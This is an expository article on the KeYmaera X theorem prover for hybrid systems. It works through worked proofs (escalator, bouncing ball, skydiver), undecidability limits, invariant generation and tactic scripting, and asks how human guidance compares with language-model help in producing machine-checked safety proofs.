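# Human-guided theorem provers for hybrid systems as a model for supervising AI-generated safety proofs

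## Hybrid systems and interactive proof

A hybrid system combines discrete steps, such as the decisions of a computer controller, with continuous change, described by differential equations. In an automatically controlled train, for example, the controller decides at separate moments whether to brake or accelerate, and the train's position and speed change continuously between those moments. Cars, aircraft and robots are also hybrid systems, and Platzer (2024), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements*, includes some biological systems and chemical processes.

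A mistake in such a controller can kill people, so engineers want to know that it is safe in every situation. Testing cannot show this, because each test run follows a single path through the system's states. Position and speed are real numbers, so even a simple system has uncountably many states. A mathematical proof can cover all the paths at once, but only in the system model, which is the formal description of the controller and its physical surroundings.

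KeYmaera X is an interactive prover for hybrid systems. A person and automatic procedures build a proof together, and the machine checks it. Interactive provers differ in how much the person does. *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, by Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, describes a range from checkers, which need a complete and detailed proof from a human, to powerful automatic provers that still take some human guidance. As early as 1966, users of the interactive prover SAM V proved a conjecture in lattice theory that nobody had proved before.

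### Hybrid programs and what one can claim about them

In KeYmaera X, the system model is a hybrid program, a short program in a language that has a few ordinary programming statements as well as differential equations.

| Statement | Name | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| x := e | assignment | give x the value of e, instantly |
| ?Q | test | carry on if Q is true, otherwise discard this run |
| α ∪ β | choice | run either α or β |
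| α∗ | repetition | run α any number of times, including zero |
| x' = f(x) | differential equation | let x change at the rate f(x) for any length of time, including zero |

A semicolon joins two programs, so α;β means "first α, then β". A differential equation can have a condition, as in x' = f(x) & Q, and then it may run only while Q is true.

Programmers tend to find the choice odd at first, because nothing in the program determines which branch runs. The program leaves this open deliberately. In Platzer's example, another vehicle on the road may accelerate or brake, and the designer of a car does not know which it will do. The car therefore has to be safe in both cases, and a proof about α ∪ β has to cover both. The program likewise leaves open how many times a loop repeats and how long a differential equation runs.

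Claims about hybrid programs are formulas of differential dynamic logic, or dL. Its central notation is the box formula [α]φ, which means that φ holds after every run of the hybrid program α. For example, [x := x−1] x>0 is true exactly when x is greater than 1 beforehand. A typical safety claim has the form ψ → [α]φ, which means that if ψ holds at the start, then φ holds after every run of α. The companion formula ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run, so it can express claims that a system can reach some goal.

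In most hybrid programs, a property that the box guarantees after every run also holds at every moment along the way, so a train is proved safe during the journey as well as at the end of it. This is because a repetition may stop after any round and a differential equation may stop at any instant, which makes each moment the end of some run.

### A complete proof: the person on the escalator

Mitsch and Platzer (2017), in *The KeYmaera X Proof IDE*, use a small system to show how a proof goes. A person stands on an escalator that moves upward with constant speed v, which is zero or more. The person's height is x. Whenever x is greater than 1 the person may take one step down, which lowers x by 1. Otherwise, or if the person prefers, the escalator just carries them up. The person starts at height 2 or above, and the claim is that they never fall off the bottom, that is, x never drops below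 0. In dL:

```
x≥2 ∧ v≥0  →  [ ((?x>1; x:=x−1) ∪ x'=v)∗ ] x≥0
```

The symbol ∧ means "and". The starting conditions are to the left of the arrow, the hybrid program is inside the box, and the claim follows the box.

The star makes the claim difficult to prove because checking it for one pass through the loop, then two, then three, would never end. A loop invariant avoids this problem. It is a property that holds at the start and that every pass through the loop preserves. If the invariant also implies the claim, then the claim holds after any number of passes. The rule for loops does not specify which invariant to use. Mitsch and Platzer choose x>0.

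The proof uses sequents to keep track of what remains to be shown. A sequent has the form Γ ⊢ Δ, with the assumptions on the left and the formula to prove on the right. If there are several formulas on the right, it is enough to show that at least one of them holds, but this proof never needs more than one. A sequent that has not yet been proved is an open goal. At first, the whole formula is the only open goal. Each step replaces a goal with one or more simpler goals that together imply it, and the proof is complete when no open goals remain.

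The first steps only move the starting conditions to the left of the ⊢. Then the loop rule, with x>0 as invariant, leaves three open goals:

```
1.  x≥2, v≥0  ⊢  x>0
2.  x>0       ⊢  x≥0
3.  x>0, v≥0  ⊢  [ (?x>1; x:=x−1) ∪ x'=v ] x>0
```

Goal 1 is that the invariant is true at the start, which holds because a number that is at least 2 is greater than 0. Goal 2 is that the invariant implies the claim, which holds because a number greater than 0 is at least 0.

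Goal 3 is that one pass through the loop preserves the invariant. Its proof can't assume x≥2, because that fact described the start and the person may be lower down after a few passes. It can still assume v≥0, because no statement in the program changes v. KeYmaeraD, an earlier prover in the same family, dropped v≥0 anyway, and its users had to write such facts into the invariant by hand, here as x>0 ∧ v≥0.

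The loop body is a choice, and every run of a choice is safe exactly when every run of each branch is safe. Goal 3 therefore splits into two goals, one for each branch.

*Stepping down.* The goal is x>0, v≥0 ⊢ [?x>1; x:=x−1] x>0. Runs that fail the test do not count, so x>1 becomes an extra assumption. The assignment then puts x−1 in place of x in the thing to show:

```
x>0, v≥0, x>1  ⊢  x−1>0
```

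Subtracting 1 from both sides of x>1 gives x−1>0. The invariant itself plays no part in this branch; the test does all the work.

*Riding up.* The goal is x>0, v≥0 ⊢ [x'=v] x>0. Since v is constant, the equation has an easy solution: after time t the height is x+vt. An axiom of dL allows the prover to put this solution in place of the differential equation, provided the result holds for every duration t≥0:

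```
x>0, v≥0  ⊢  for all t≥0:  x+vt>0
```

Since v and t are both at least 0, so is vt, and therefore x+vt ≥ x > 0. This step needs v≥0. If the escalator ran downward with v=−1, a person starting at height 1 would be at height −1 after two units of time.

The proof has no open goals, so the formula holds for every starting height of at least 2, every non-negative speed and every sequence of steps and rides. KeYmaera X settles the inequalities, which are trivial here, by quantifier elimination, a procedure that decides formulas of real arithmetic.

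### What the person contributes

Almost every step above follows from the shape of the formula, so a program can do it without any information about escalators. A choice splits into two goals, a test becomes an assumption, and an assignment becomes a substitution. The exception is the invariant. Mitsch and Platzer report that KeYmaera X proves the whole example automatically once someone writes a suitable invariant into the input file.

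A proof can get stuck because the invariant is badly chosen or because the claim is false. If somebody tries the starting condition x≥2 as the invariant, it is true at the start and implies the claim, but the step-down branch ends in the goal x≥2, v≥0, x>1 ⊢ x−1≥2, which is false for x=2. The proof is stuck even though the escalator is safe. If the invariant is x>0 again but the system model mistakenly has the test ?x>0 instead of ?x>1, the same branch ends in x>0, v≥0 ⊢ x−1>0, which is false for x=0.5. No invariant will help in this case because the claim is false. A person who starts at 2.5 can take three steps down and arrive at −0.5.

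In both cases the user sees an open goal that does not hold. KeYmaera X has a tool that looks for counterexamples, which are values that make everything on the left of the goal true and everything on the right false. A counterexample refutes the current goal, but that goal may be false only because of an unlucky choice made earlier in the proof. Somebody has to work out whether to change the invariant or the system model.

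The escalator is also an easy case because the claim x≥0 would itself have served as the invariant, so a program that tried obvious candidates would have succeeded at once. Often such a program would fail. In *KeYmaera*, Platzer and Quesel (2008) prove that a bouncing ball that starts at rest at height H and loses energy at each bounce keeps its height h between 0 and H. This property is not an invariant, since a ball at height H with some upward speed would rise above H. The invariant they use is v² ≤ 2g(H−h) together with h≥0, where v is now the ball's speed and g is gravity. It means that the ball never has more energy than it started with. This holds because v²+2gh stays constant in free flight and a bounce only makes v² smaller. Platzer and Quesel found the invariant by letting the prover analyse the flight automatically and then picking the relevant conditions out of the resulting formula,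 so the idea came partly from the machine. But the original claim does not mention speed, and recognising which conditions mattered took some physics.

### Where KeYmaera X comes from

André Platzer and Jan-David Quesel wrote the original KeYmaera at the University of Oldenburg. *A Retrospective on Developing Hybrid System Provers in the KeYmaera Family* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2020) dates its first release to 2 November 2007. KeYmaera extended KeY, a prover for Java programs, and its name is a pun on the Chimera, the hybrid monster of Greek myth. KeYmaeraD followed in 2011, and KeYmaera X in April 2015. The three provers use the same logic but share no code.

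*KeYmaera X*, a paper published that year by Nathan Fulton, Stefan Mitsch, Quesel, Marcus Völp and Platzer, presented the prover of the same name. All five were at Carnegie Mellon University, and Völp was also at the Technical University of Dresden. They wrote a new prover because the old one had become hard to extend, and they put everything that a proof's validity depends on in a small kernel. Researchers have since used KeYmaera X to verify collision avoidance for aircraft (the US Federal Aviation Administration's ACAS X), obstacle avoidance for ground robots, and train control.

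KeYmaera X has an early connection with AI safety through research funding. *Bellerophon*, a 2017 paper by Fulton, Mitsch and colleagues, describes the language in which KeYmaera X users write proof steps. Its acknowledged funders include the AI programme of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. The institute launched the programme in 2015 and awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers in the first round, according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Its *Faster Verification of AI-based Cyber-physical Systems* lists Platzer's project with a recommended $200,000. The project aimed to reduce the work of verifying cars, aircraft and robots that contain AI. The AI was part of the system being verified, and people still did the proving with the help of good tools.

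Provers for hybrid systems still depend to a considerable extent on human guidance. A yearly comparison runs them on the same problems with different amounts of help, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest figures. On eight case studies about trains, aircraft and robots, KeYmaera X proved all eight with scripts that people had written for the purpose, and five on its own. On 141 problems about nonlinear differential equations, it proved 101 with scripts and 85 without. The automatic figure for these problems was 59 a year earlier, so the gap is closing, but the automatic score did not change on the case studies, which are closer to the problems an engineer would bring to the prover.

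Human experts are no longer the only source of that help. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) had a language model, an AI system trained on text, propose the invariants and proof steps to KeYmaera X. The prover's designers intended a person to supply what the search cannot find, so the question is what changes when an AI supplies it instead.

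## Why automatic proof search gets stuck

In the escalator proof, software could do everything except choose the invariant. Better software will find more invariants, but no program can prove every true safety claim about hybrid systems.

### What undecidability rules out

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if some algorithm answers every one of them correctly in finite time. It is semidecidable if some algorithm halts with "yes" exactly when the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. Whether a program ever halts is semidecidable, because one can run the program and wait. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that it is not decidable. The opposite question, whether a program runs forever, is not even semidecidable. If it were, one could decide halting by running both procedures side by side, because one of them would always finish.

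A safety claim resembles the claim that a program runs forever, since both state that something never happens. A hybrid program with no physics in it is enough to make the problem appear:

```
x=0 ∧ y=0  →  [ (x:=x+1 ∪ y:=y+1)∗ ] p(x,y)≠0
```

Here p is a polynomial with integer coefficients. The loop can reach every pair of natural numbers, so the claim is true exactly when p(x,y)=0 has no solution in natural numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for all polynomials if p may have enough variables, each with its own branch in the loop. If a solution exists, trying all combinations will find it, so the existence of a solution is semidecidable. The safety claim, that no solution exists, is therefore not semidecidable.

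*Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) gives the general reason: hybrid programs contain a complete programming language, so they inherit every undecidable question about ordinary programs. Therefore, no sound set of rules that a computer can apply will prove every valid dL formula.

This holds for any algorithm, including a language model of any size. But the result is about the whole class of claims. It does not show that a particular train controller is too hard, or that a person would succeed where a program fails. A person using KeYmaera X can only build proofs from the prover's rules, and a program that listed all possible proofs, shortest first, would eventually find each of them. If a true claim has no proof in those rules, the person can't prove it either.

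Fulton and colleagues argue that human insight is needed because the problem is undecidable and because practical cases are difficult. Only the second reason supports their claim. Searching through all possible proofs takes far too long, and the right idea shortens the search. That idea need not come from a human, since Kabra and colleagues obtained usable invariants from a language model.

### Loops

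KeYmaera X's automatic unfold procedure works through choices, tests and assignments and stops at the first loop or differential equation. Getting past a loop requires a candidate invariant.

The text of the problem is an obvious source of candidates, but the escalator's starting condition, x≥2, failed because a person at height 2 can step down to 1. A program might try to repair the guess by lowering the bound just enough to include the new height. That gives x≥1, which fails because a person at 1.5 can step down to 0.5. Lowering the bound again to x≥0.5 also fails, because a person at 1.25 can step down to 0.25.

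This repair never ends. For any bound c above 0 and up to 2, a person at height 1+c/2 satisfies x≥c and can step down to c/2, which is below c. The test ?x>1 ensures that every step lands above 0, so every new bound is also above 0 and fails in the same way. The only bound that works is 0, which the procedure approaches but never reaches.

A person can see the answer immediately from the test ?x>1, and a program that starts from the claim x≥0 already has it. Only one reasonable search method fails on the escalator, but other methods fail on other systems.

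### Differential equations

For the ride up the escalator, the prover could replace the differential equation by its solution, x+vt. This works less often than one might hope. *CESAR* (2023), a paper on synthesising safe conditions for controllers, includes a parachutist with height x and falling speed v:

```
x' = −v,   v' = g − r·v²
```

Gravity is g and the drag coefficient is r. The equations are short, but the solution for v contains a hyperbolic tangent, and the solution for x contains the logarithm of a hyperbolic cosine. Substituting these solutions into the goal produces a formula outside the arithmetic that quantifier elimination can decide. Many other differential equations have no closed-form solution.

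The alternative is a differential invariant, a property that the prover shows to persist by checking rates of change instead of solving the equation. For the bouncing ball in flight, with h'=v and v'=−g, the quantity v²+2gh stays constant because its rate of change is 2v·(−g) + 2g·v = 0.

Sometimes a true invariant resists this argument. Let x'=−x, and let x be positive at the start. Then x shrinks forever but never reaches 0, so x>0 is an invariant. Yet the rate of change is negative, and the sign of the rate alone doesn't show that x stops short of 0. Platzer and Tan (2018), in *Differential Equation Axiomatization*, handle such cases with differential ghosts, extra variables that exist only for the sake of the proof. Here one can add a variable y with y'=y/2. The rate of change of xy² is then

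```
(−x)·y² + x·2y·(y/2)  =  −xy² + xy²  =  0
```

The variable y is invented and corresponds to nothing in the physical system, so one can choose its starting value to make xy²=1. The product then stays at 1, which would be impossible if x ever became 0 or negative.

### Real arithmetic

Once the loops and differential equations are gone, the remaining goals are statements about real numbers, such as x−1>0. Alfred Tarski showed that these are decidable if they contain only polynomials, but deciding them can be slow. Mitsch and Platzer note that the running time of decision procedures is doubly exponential in the number of alternations between "for all" and "there is", and that practical implementations are doubly exponential in the number of variables. The doubly exponential function 2^(2^n), for example, is 16 for n=2, 65,536 for n=4 and about 18 billion billion for n=6. A goal with a dozen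 variables can therefore take too long to decide in practice, even though it is decidable.

Richer arithmetic makes automatic proof search even harder. Platzer and Tan (2019), in *Differential Equation Invariance Axiomatization*, point out that quantifier elimination is impossible once formulas contain the exponential function, and that arithmetic with sines and cosines is undecidable. The zeros of the sine function are evenly spaced, so they can represent the whole numbers, and Matiyasevich's proof that whole-number equations are undecidable then applies.

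In the yearly prover comparison, Mitsch, Patel and colleagues (2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*) found that hints such as invariants let KeYmaera X solve only one more of the eight case studies than automatic search did. The last two, which had harder arithmetic, needed full proof scripts. Eight problems are a small sample, but a good invariant is evidently not always enough for systems of realistic size.

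### Finding an invariant and checking one

Platzer's relative completeness theorem, first published in 2008, shows in a precise sense that proof search does not get stuck because the dL calculus lacks a rule. If the calculus could use every true statement that is only about differential equations, it could prove every valid dL formula, including those that mix differential equations with loops, choices and tests. A companion theorem from 2012 establishes the same result using true statements about discrete programs instead.

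dL remains undecidable despite this, because no algorithm can supply all the statements that the theorem takes for granted. For ordinary programs, logicians usually prove completeness relative to the logic of the data. That cannot work for dL, because its data are real numbers, whose arithmetic is decidable. Completeness relative to that arithmetic would make valid dL formulas semidecidable, which they are not. The difficulty comes from how the system changes over time. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the only thing that can go wrong in theory when the claim is valid is that the invariants the proof needs can be expressed in dL but not in real arithmetic.

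Checking a proposed invariant of a differential equation is mechanical. Let P be a formula of real arithmetic and x'=f(x) a differential equation with polynomials on the right. Platzer and Tan showed that dL can reduce the validity of P → [x'=f(x)]P to an equivalent question of real arithmetic, which can be decided by quantifier elimination. dL can therefore prove every true invariant of this kind and refute every false one. Their proof is constructive and shows how to build the ghosts, so nobody has to invent them.

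Platzer and Tan call finding P the remaining practical challenge. There are infinitely many candidate formulas. A program that checks them one by one will eventually find a suitable invariant if one exists in real arithmetic, but will run forever if none does. A wrong proposal wastes some time but does no other harm, and the check is the same whether an engineer, a search program or a language model proposed the formula.

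With loops, search and checking are harder to separate, because checking a loop invariant can itself require a search. Checking x>0 for the escalator required only a few inequalities, but a loop body can contain a differential equation that the prover cannot solve. The check may then require a differential invariant that somebody still has to find, as in the skydiver proof by Fulton and colleagues, where the hard part was a bound on the falling speed.

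### How Pegasus searches

Pegasus, which generates differential invariants for KeYmaera X, combines several existing methods with different strengths. One method looks for Darboux polynomials, which are polynomials p whose rate of change along the differential equation satisfies p' = q·p for some polynomial q. This equation keeps p at 0 once it is 0, so p cannot cross from positive to negative, and p ≥ 0 is therefore an invariant.

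The parachutist shows how algebra can replace guessing. One can try p = a+bv and q = c+dv, with four unknown numbers. The rate of change of p is b(g−rv²), and this has to equal (c+dv)(a+bv) for every v. Comparing the constant terms, the terms with v and the terms with v² gives three equations:

```
bg = ac,    0 = ad + bc,    −br = bd
```

Apart from constants and constant factors, the only solutions for p are √g − √r·v and √g + √r·v. In *CESAR*, Pegasus found both polynomials. It also found the constant √g, which is useless as an invariant, and a filter removed it. The condition √g − √r·v ≥ 0 means v ≤ √(g/r), where √(g/r) is the terminal speed at which drag balances gravity. A parachutist who starts below this speed never exceeds it. Pegasus obtained this bound from the form of the equations, without the knowledge of physics an engineer would use.

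The search covers only polynomials of a chosen degree. Raising the degree adds unknown coefficients and makes the equations harder to solve, so at some point the program has to stop, even though a polynomial of the next degree might have worked.

How often automatic search succeeds depends on the problems. In the 2026 comparison by Mitsch and colleagues, automatic mode proved 60 percent of the nonlinear problems, with a limit of 60 seconds for each. That figure is for the whole automatic mode, of which invariant generation is only a part. The successful proofs took 1.7 seconds on average and at most 34.9, so a somewhat longer limit would probably have produced few more proofs.

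The previous year's results are better for judging what an invariant is worth. In 2025 hints raised the score on the same problems from 59 to 96, and full scripts raised it to 107, as Mitsch and colleagues report. Hints thus accounted for 37 of the 48 problems that separated automatic search from full scripts. (The 2026 figure for hints, 56, is not comparable. KeYmaera X no longer switches to full automation when a user's own proof steps fail.)

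People also fail to find invariants for some of these problems. HHLPy, another prover in the comparison, requires its users to write the invariants. Its team verified 103 of the 141 problems and had not found a suitable invariant for most of the others.

### False, or true and unproved

When the search stops at an open goal, the goal may be false, or it may be true but unproved. A counterexample shows that the goal is false, but whether the original claim is also false depends on the steps that led to the goal.

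The rules for choices, tests and assignments replace a goal with new goals that hold exactly when the old one does. If a proof has used only these rules, a counterexample to the open goal also refutes the original claim. The loop rule works in only one direction, so a suitable invariant proves the claim, but an unsuitable one doesn't show whether the claim is true.

The counterexample may even describe a state the system never reaches. The bouncing ball's claim 0≤h≤H failed as an invariant because a ball moving upward at height H would rise above H, but a ball that starts at rest at H never gets into that state.

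Refuting a safety claim means showing that the system can run from a permitted start to a bad state. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) showed that dL can prove every true reachability claim that is robust, meaning that it stays true under sufficiently small changes to the values. Writing the claim with strict inequalities such as x>0 in the conclusion and weak ones such as x≥0 in the assumptions ensures this robustness. A controller in such a claim may not test whether two real numbers are exactly equal, which no real controller could do anyway. A program that lists all proofs will therefore eventually find one for every system that is unsafe in this robust sense, although nobody can say in advance how long it will take.

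Robustness gives no such guarantee for safety claims. In the polynomial example, p(x,y) is always a whole number, so the claim p(x,y)≠0 is equivalent to the strict inequality p(x,y)²>1/2, which is just as hard to prove. If a search for unsafe runs has found nothing after a week, the engineer still does not know whether to look for a better invariant or for a mistake in the system model.

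## How a person steers the proof with tactics

An engineer who has thought of a better invariant needs to insert it at the right place in the proof and leave the rest to the software. In KeYmaera X, engineers do this with tactics. A tactic is a program that takes a list of open goals and returns a new list, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. People write tactics in a language that Fulton and colleagues named Bellerophon. A mistake in a tactic can waste time but can't make a false claim count as proved, because only the kernel can mark a goal as proved.

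### The tactic language

The smallest tactics apply a single proof rule. For example, `implyR` moves the left side of an arrow into the assumptions, and `choiceb` splits a claim about a choice into one claim for each branch. `QE` runs quantifier elimination. Some tactics, such as `loop(x>0, 1)`, need a formula as input. This one applies the loop rule with x>0 as the invariant. The 1 refers to the first formula to the right of ⊢, and negative numbers refer to formulas on the left.

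A few operators combine small tactics into larger ones:

```
e ; f          run e, then run f on the result
e | f          run e; if e fails, run f instead
e*             repeat e for as long as it applies
?(e)           run e if it works, otherwise carry on
<(e, f, ...)   run e on the first open goal, f on the second, and so on
```

The semicolon and the star also occur in hybrid programs, but here they combine proof steps. The escalator proof fits into a few lines:

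```
implyR(1) ; loop(x>0, 1) ; <(
    QE,
    QE,
    unfold ; <( QE, ODE(1) )
)
```

The three entries after `loop` handle the three goals that the loop rule leaves. In the third, `unfold` carries out the steps before the differential equation x'=v. `QE` then proves the goal for stepping down, and `ODE` handles the differential equation for riding up.

Because a loop or a differential equation may need an invariant, `unfold` leaves both to a person or to a more ambitious tactic.

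### How automatic search works

The more ambitious tactics are themselves short Bellerophon programs. Fulton and colleagues give a simplified version of `ODE`, which searches for proofs about differential equations:

```
ODEStep       =  dI | dgAuto | dW | ...
ODEInvSearch  =  dC(next candidate) ; <( ODE, ODEStep )  |  solve
ODE           =  ( ODEStep | ODEInvSearch )*
```

`ODEStep` contains techniques that always terminate. `dI` tries to prove the claim as a differential invariant by comparing rates of change. `dgAuto` does the same after adding a differential ghost. `dW` checks whether the claim already follows from the condition attached to the differential equation, which is Q in x'=f(x) & Q.

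If none of these works, `ODEInvSearch` takes a candidate invariant from a generator and applies `dC`, a differential cut, which is the equivalent of a lemma for differential equations. The cut creates one goal to prove the candidate and a second to prove the original claim with the candidate added to the condition Q. `ODEStep` must prove the candidate without further cuts, and then the whole search starts again on the second goal. If no candidate succeeds and the equation has a usable solution, `solve` replaces the equation with that solution.

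The tactic for complete hybrid systems fits on one line. Fulton and colleagues call it `master`, and later versions of KeYmaera X call it `auto`:

```
master  =  OnAll( prop | step | close | QE | loop | ODE )*
```

`OnAll` applies the part in brackets to every open goal. For each goal, the tactic first tries purely logical reasoning (`prop`), then applies the rule that fits the shape of the hybrid program (`step`), and then checks whether the goal is trivially true (`close`). It tries quantifier elimination, which can be slow, only after these quick attempts, and finally tries the loop rule with a generated invariant and the search for differential equations. The real implementation has more parts, and its developers tuned the order by experience.

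Automatic search is therefore a tactic like any other, and a person can use it on one branch of a proof and work through another by hand. An example script in the 2026 prover comparison by Mitsch and colleagues splits a simple vehicle's controller into accelerating and braking, uses `auto` on the accelerating branch, and spells out the two steps that prove the braking branch.

### The skydiver

Fulton and colleagues chose a skydiver as their main example because the proof needs almost every kind of help. The altitude is x, and v is the velocity, which is negative on the way down. The drag coefficient r equals a while the parachute is closed and the larger value p once it is open. With an open parachute, drag balances gravity at the speed √(g/p), abbreviated here as c. The skydiver makes a decision at least every T seconds:

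```
( ( ?(r=a ∧ v−g·T > −c)  ∪  r:=p ) ;
  t:=0 ;
  { x'=v, v'=r·v²−g, t'=1  &  x≥0 ∧ v<0 ∧ t≤T } )∗
```

The first branch of the choice keeps the parachute closed, which the test allows only if the skydiver would stay slower than c until the next decision even without air resistance. The other branch opens the parachute, which then stays open. The claim is that the skydiver lands safely, x=0 → |v|≤|m|, where |m| is the highest safe landing speed and m<−c. At the start, the parachute is closed and the skydiver is slower than c.

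The claim cannot serve as the loop invariant because it doesn't constrain the speed in the air. Fulton and colleagues instead use J, the conjunction of all the starting conditions except r=a, which becomes false when the parachute opens. The most important part of J is v>−c. The script begins like the one for the escalator, with J in place of x>0. Quantifier elimination proves that J holds at the start and implies the claim. `unfold` reduces one pass through the loop to two goals about differential equations, one with the parachute closed and one with it open.

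Most of J is easy to prove in both cases. The differential equation already includes x≥0 and v<0 as conditions, so `dW` proves them. Others, such as g>0 and m<−c, contain only constants, and `dI` proves them because neither side changes. The remaining condition, v>−c, needs a different argument in each case.

*Parachute closed.* Let v₀ be the velocity at the last decision. The argument is a chain of inequalities:

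```
v  ≥  v₀ − g·t  ≥  v₀ − g·T  >  −c
```

The script adds each link with its own cut. For the first link, `dI` compares the two sides' rates of change. The left side changes at a·v²−g and the right side at −g, so the left side never falls below the right. The second link follows from t≤T. The third contains nothing that changes, and the controller's test established it before the dive continued.

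All that remains is to conclude v>−c from the chain. A schoolchild could do this, but Fulton and colleagues report that quantifier elimination takes at least 15 minutes for it on a machine with 32 cores. The chain contains six variables as well as products and a square root, and there are further assumptions about the constants. The procedure has to analyse all of this arithmetic, although the conclusion does not depend on it. The remedy is a lemma that leaves the arithmetic out:

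```
for all A, B, C, D:   A≥B ∧ B≥C ∧ C>D  →  A>D
```

The script proves this general fact and then substitutes v for A, v₀−g·t for B, v₀−g·T for C and −c for D. Bellerophon can also abbreviate complicated expressions before it calls quantifier elimination, which has much the same effect.

*Parachute open.* Below the speed c, drag is weaker than gravity, so the skydiver still speeds up and v moves towards −c without ever reaching it. Comparing rates of change fails here for the same reason as with x'=−x and x>0, and a ghost again solves the problem. The new variable y has the equation y' = −½·p·(v−c)·y, and its starting value makes y²(v+c) equal to 1. The rate of change of this product is

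```
y²·v' + 2y·y'·(v+c)  =  y²·(p·v²−g) − y²·p·(v²−c²)  =  0
```

The last step uses p·c²=g, which defines c. The product stays at 1, so v+c remains positive.

Fulton and colleagues omit the last factor, y, from their printed equation for y, and without it the product would not stay constant. A reader can easily miss this error, but the prover could not have completed the proof with it. Mitsch and colleagues give the correct equation in the 2025 prover comparison. A person may not have to invent this ghost, since the `ODE` tactic can construct it automatically.

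### What kinds of help people give

In the skydiver proof, a person intervenes in three ways: by giving hints, choosing tactics, and simplifying the arithmetic. They can also change the system model or the claim, but that changes what the proof is about.

A hint is a formula for the prover to use, such as J or one of the cuts. People can write hints into the input file next to the loop or differential equation they belong to, without writing any script. In the 2025 version of the skydiver, a single hint for the closed parachute replaces the chain of cuts:

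```
v − g·(T−t)  >  −c
```

At t=0, the inequality is the controller's test. After that, its left side changes at the rate a·v², which is never negative, so the inequality stays true. Since t≤T, the inequality also implies v>−c. The person who found it needed the same insight about the skydiver as before, but expressed it in a form that requires fewer steps.

Hints can save a lot of work. In the 2026 comparison, the HHLPy team verified a water tank whose controller opens and closes a valve. No single differential invariant covered all the valve's settings, so the team split the differential equation into three cases and gave each its own invariants. One invariant is that, while the level rises at a rate of 10, it stays below 1090+10·t for up to one unit of time. HHLPy generated more than 690 proof goals from a handful of such formulas and proved them all automatically, which established that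 the level stays between 190 and 1100.

A person decides how the proof proceeds by choosing tactics. This choice can matter even when the invariant is known, as a pendulum example from the 2025 comparison shows. The pendulum receives occasional pushes, and the goal is to prove that it never swings up to the horizontal. The loop invariant combines a bound on the pendulum's energy with the claim about its angle. The script directs the prover to use the energy bound alone as an intermediate step, so that the proof search for differential equations can focus on it. The bound is already part of the invariant, so the person contributes only the decision to use it separately.

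A person often simplifies the arithmetic by deciding what to leave out. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Mitsch, Huerta y Munive et al., 2020) describes a robot that has to avoid moving obstacles, where the proof ends in formulas too large for the available arithmetic solvers. The person helps by selecting the relevant assumptions, eliminating variables and simplifying what is left. To avoid squares in the distance between robot and obstacle, they can prove that the two are far enough apart in one coordinate, because the actual distance is at least as large.

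Unneeded assumptions can slow a proof even when they are correct. An earlier version of KeYmaera X accidentally discarded some arithmetic facts. After the developers fixed this, some of the large case studies took longer because the solvers had more facts to process, though automatic search became more successful in other categories. A person can avoid the slowdown with the keyword `using`, which restricts a step to a list of named assumptions.

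Mitsch and Platzer point out that invariants are easy to separate from the rest of a proof, but picking and transforming formulas for the arithmetic is more invasive. A hint describes something about the system, so an engineer who knows how skydivers fall could write it without seeing the proof. Whoever wrote the lemma about A, B, C and D had to look at the goal where the solver was stuck and recognise which parts of it were irrelevant.

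### What the person sees when the search stops

A person who takes over from automatic search needs to understand goals that a program produced. The proof branches quickly, and the full tree would not fit on a screen. KeYmaera X therefore shows each open goal in its own tab, together with the path that leads to it. The path runs from the original claim at the bottom to the open goal at the top, and each step is labeled with its rule. Users can collapse the parts of the path that don't interest them.

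If the goal looks false, the user can run the counterexample search. If it looks true, a user who knows which formula to work on can click on it and get a list of the tactics that apply there. For a loop, the list includes a rule that unrolls the loop once and the loop rule, which comes with an empty field for the invariant and a preview of the three goals it will produce. A user who knows which tactic to use but not where can pick it from a menu, and the software finds a formula it applies to.

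Users can also postpone the choice of invariant. Mitsch (2021), in *Implicit and Explicit Proof Management in KeYmaera X*, describes proofs that use a placeholder until somebody has a better idea. With J(x) as a placeholder, the escalator proof can continue to these four goals:

```
x≥2, v≥0         ⊢  J(x)
J(x)             ⊢  x≥0
J(x), v≥0, x>1   ⊢  J(x−1)
J(x), v≥0        ⊢  [x'=v] J(x)
```

Together they list everything the invariant has to satisfy. The person can study the list before choosing a formula, which the prover then inserts throughout the proof.

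The older KeYmaera was easier to steer in one way: users could stop the automatic search at any moment, go back to where it had gone wrong, do a few steps by hand and restart it. Mitsch and Platzer recall in their retrospective that users particularly admired this. In KeYmaera X, a tactic normally runs to its end and returns whatever goals are left. If a user stopped it after ten seconds, it might leave different goals each time, and nobody could reproduce the proof. As a partial remedy, KeYmaera X can run tactics in an exploratory mode and record their internal steps.

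### From clicks to scripts

While a user clicks through a proof, KeYmaera X writes the corresponding tactic script. The script and the graphical view belong to the same proof, so a user can switch between clicking and editing the text. KeYmaera X's *Documentation* recommends learning the tactic language by watching the script grow.

The steps in the escalator script above refer to formulas by position and to branches by order. Mitsch shows scripts that instead record the full text of the formula each step works on and label the branches of a loop proof "Init", "Post" and "Step". These scripts are longer, but a reader can follow them without running the prover. Users can also store a finished piece of a proof as a lemma. A lemma with placeholders can be used in proofs about different systems.

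Scripts are much easier to rerun, modify and check than a series of clicks, according to Mitsch and Platzer's retrospective. But they need maintenance. When the automatic tactics improve, a step that used to leave two goals may leave only one, and the rest of the script no longer matches the goals.

### How much of the proof the person writes

In the slides for their Bellerophon paper, Fulton and colleagues count the lines of tactic, the conceptual proof steps and the axiom applications for four theorems about robots:

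| Theorem | Axiom applications | Conceptual steps | Lines of tactic | Axiom applications per line (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static safety | 30,355 | 71 | 12 | 2,530 |
| Passive-friendly safety | 68,620 | 140 | 45 | 1,520 |
| Orientation safety | 173,989 | 108 | 15 | 11,600 |
| Pass intersection liveness | 61,878 | 440 | 234 | 260 |

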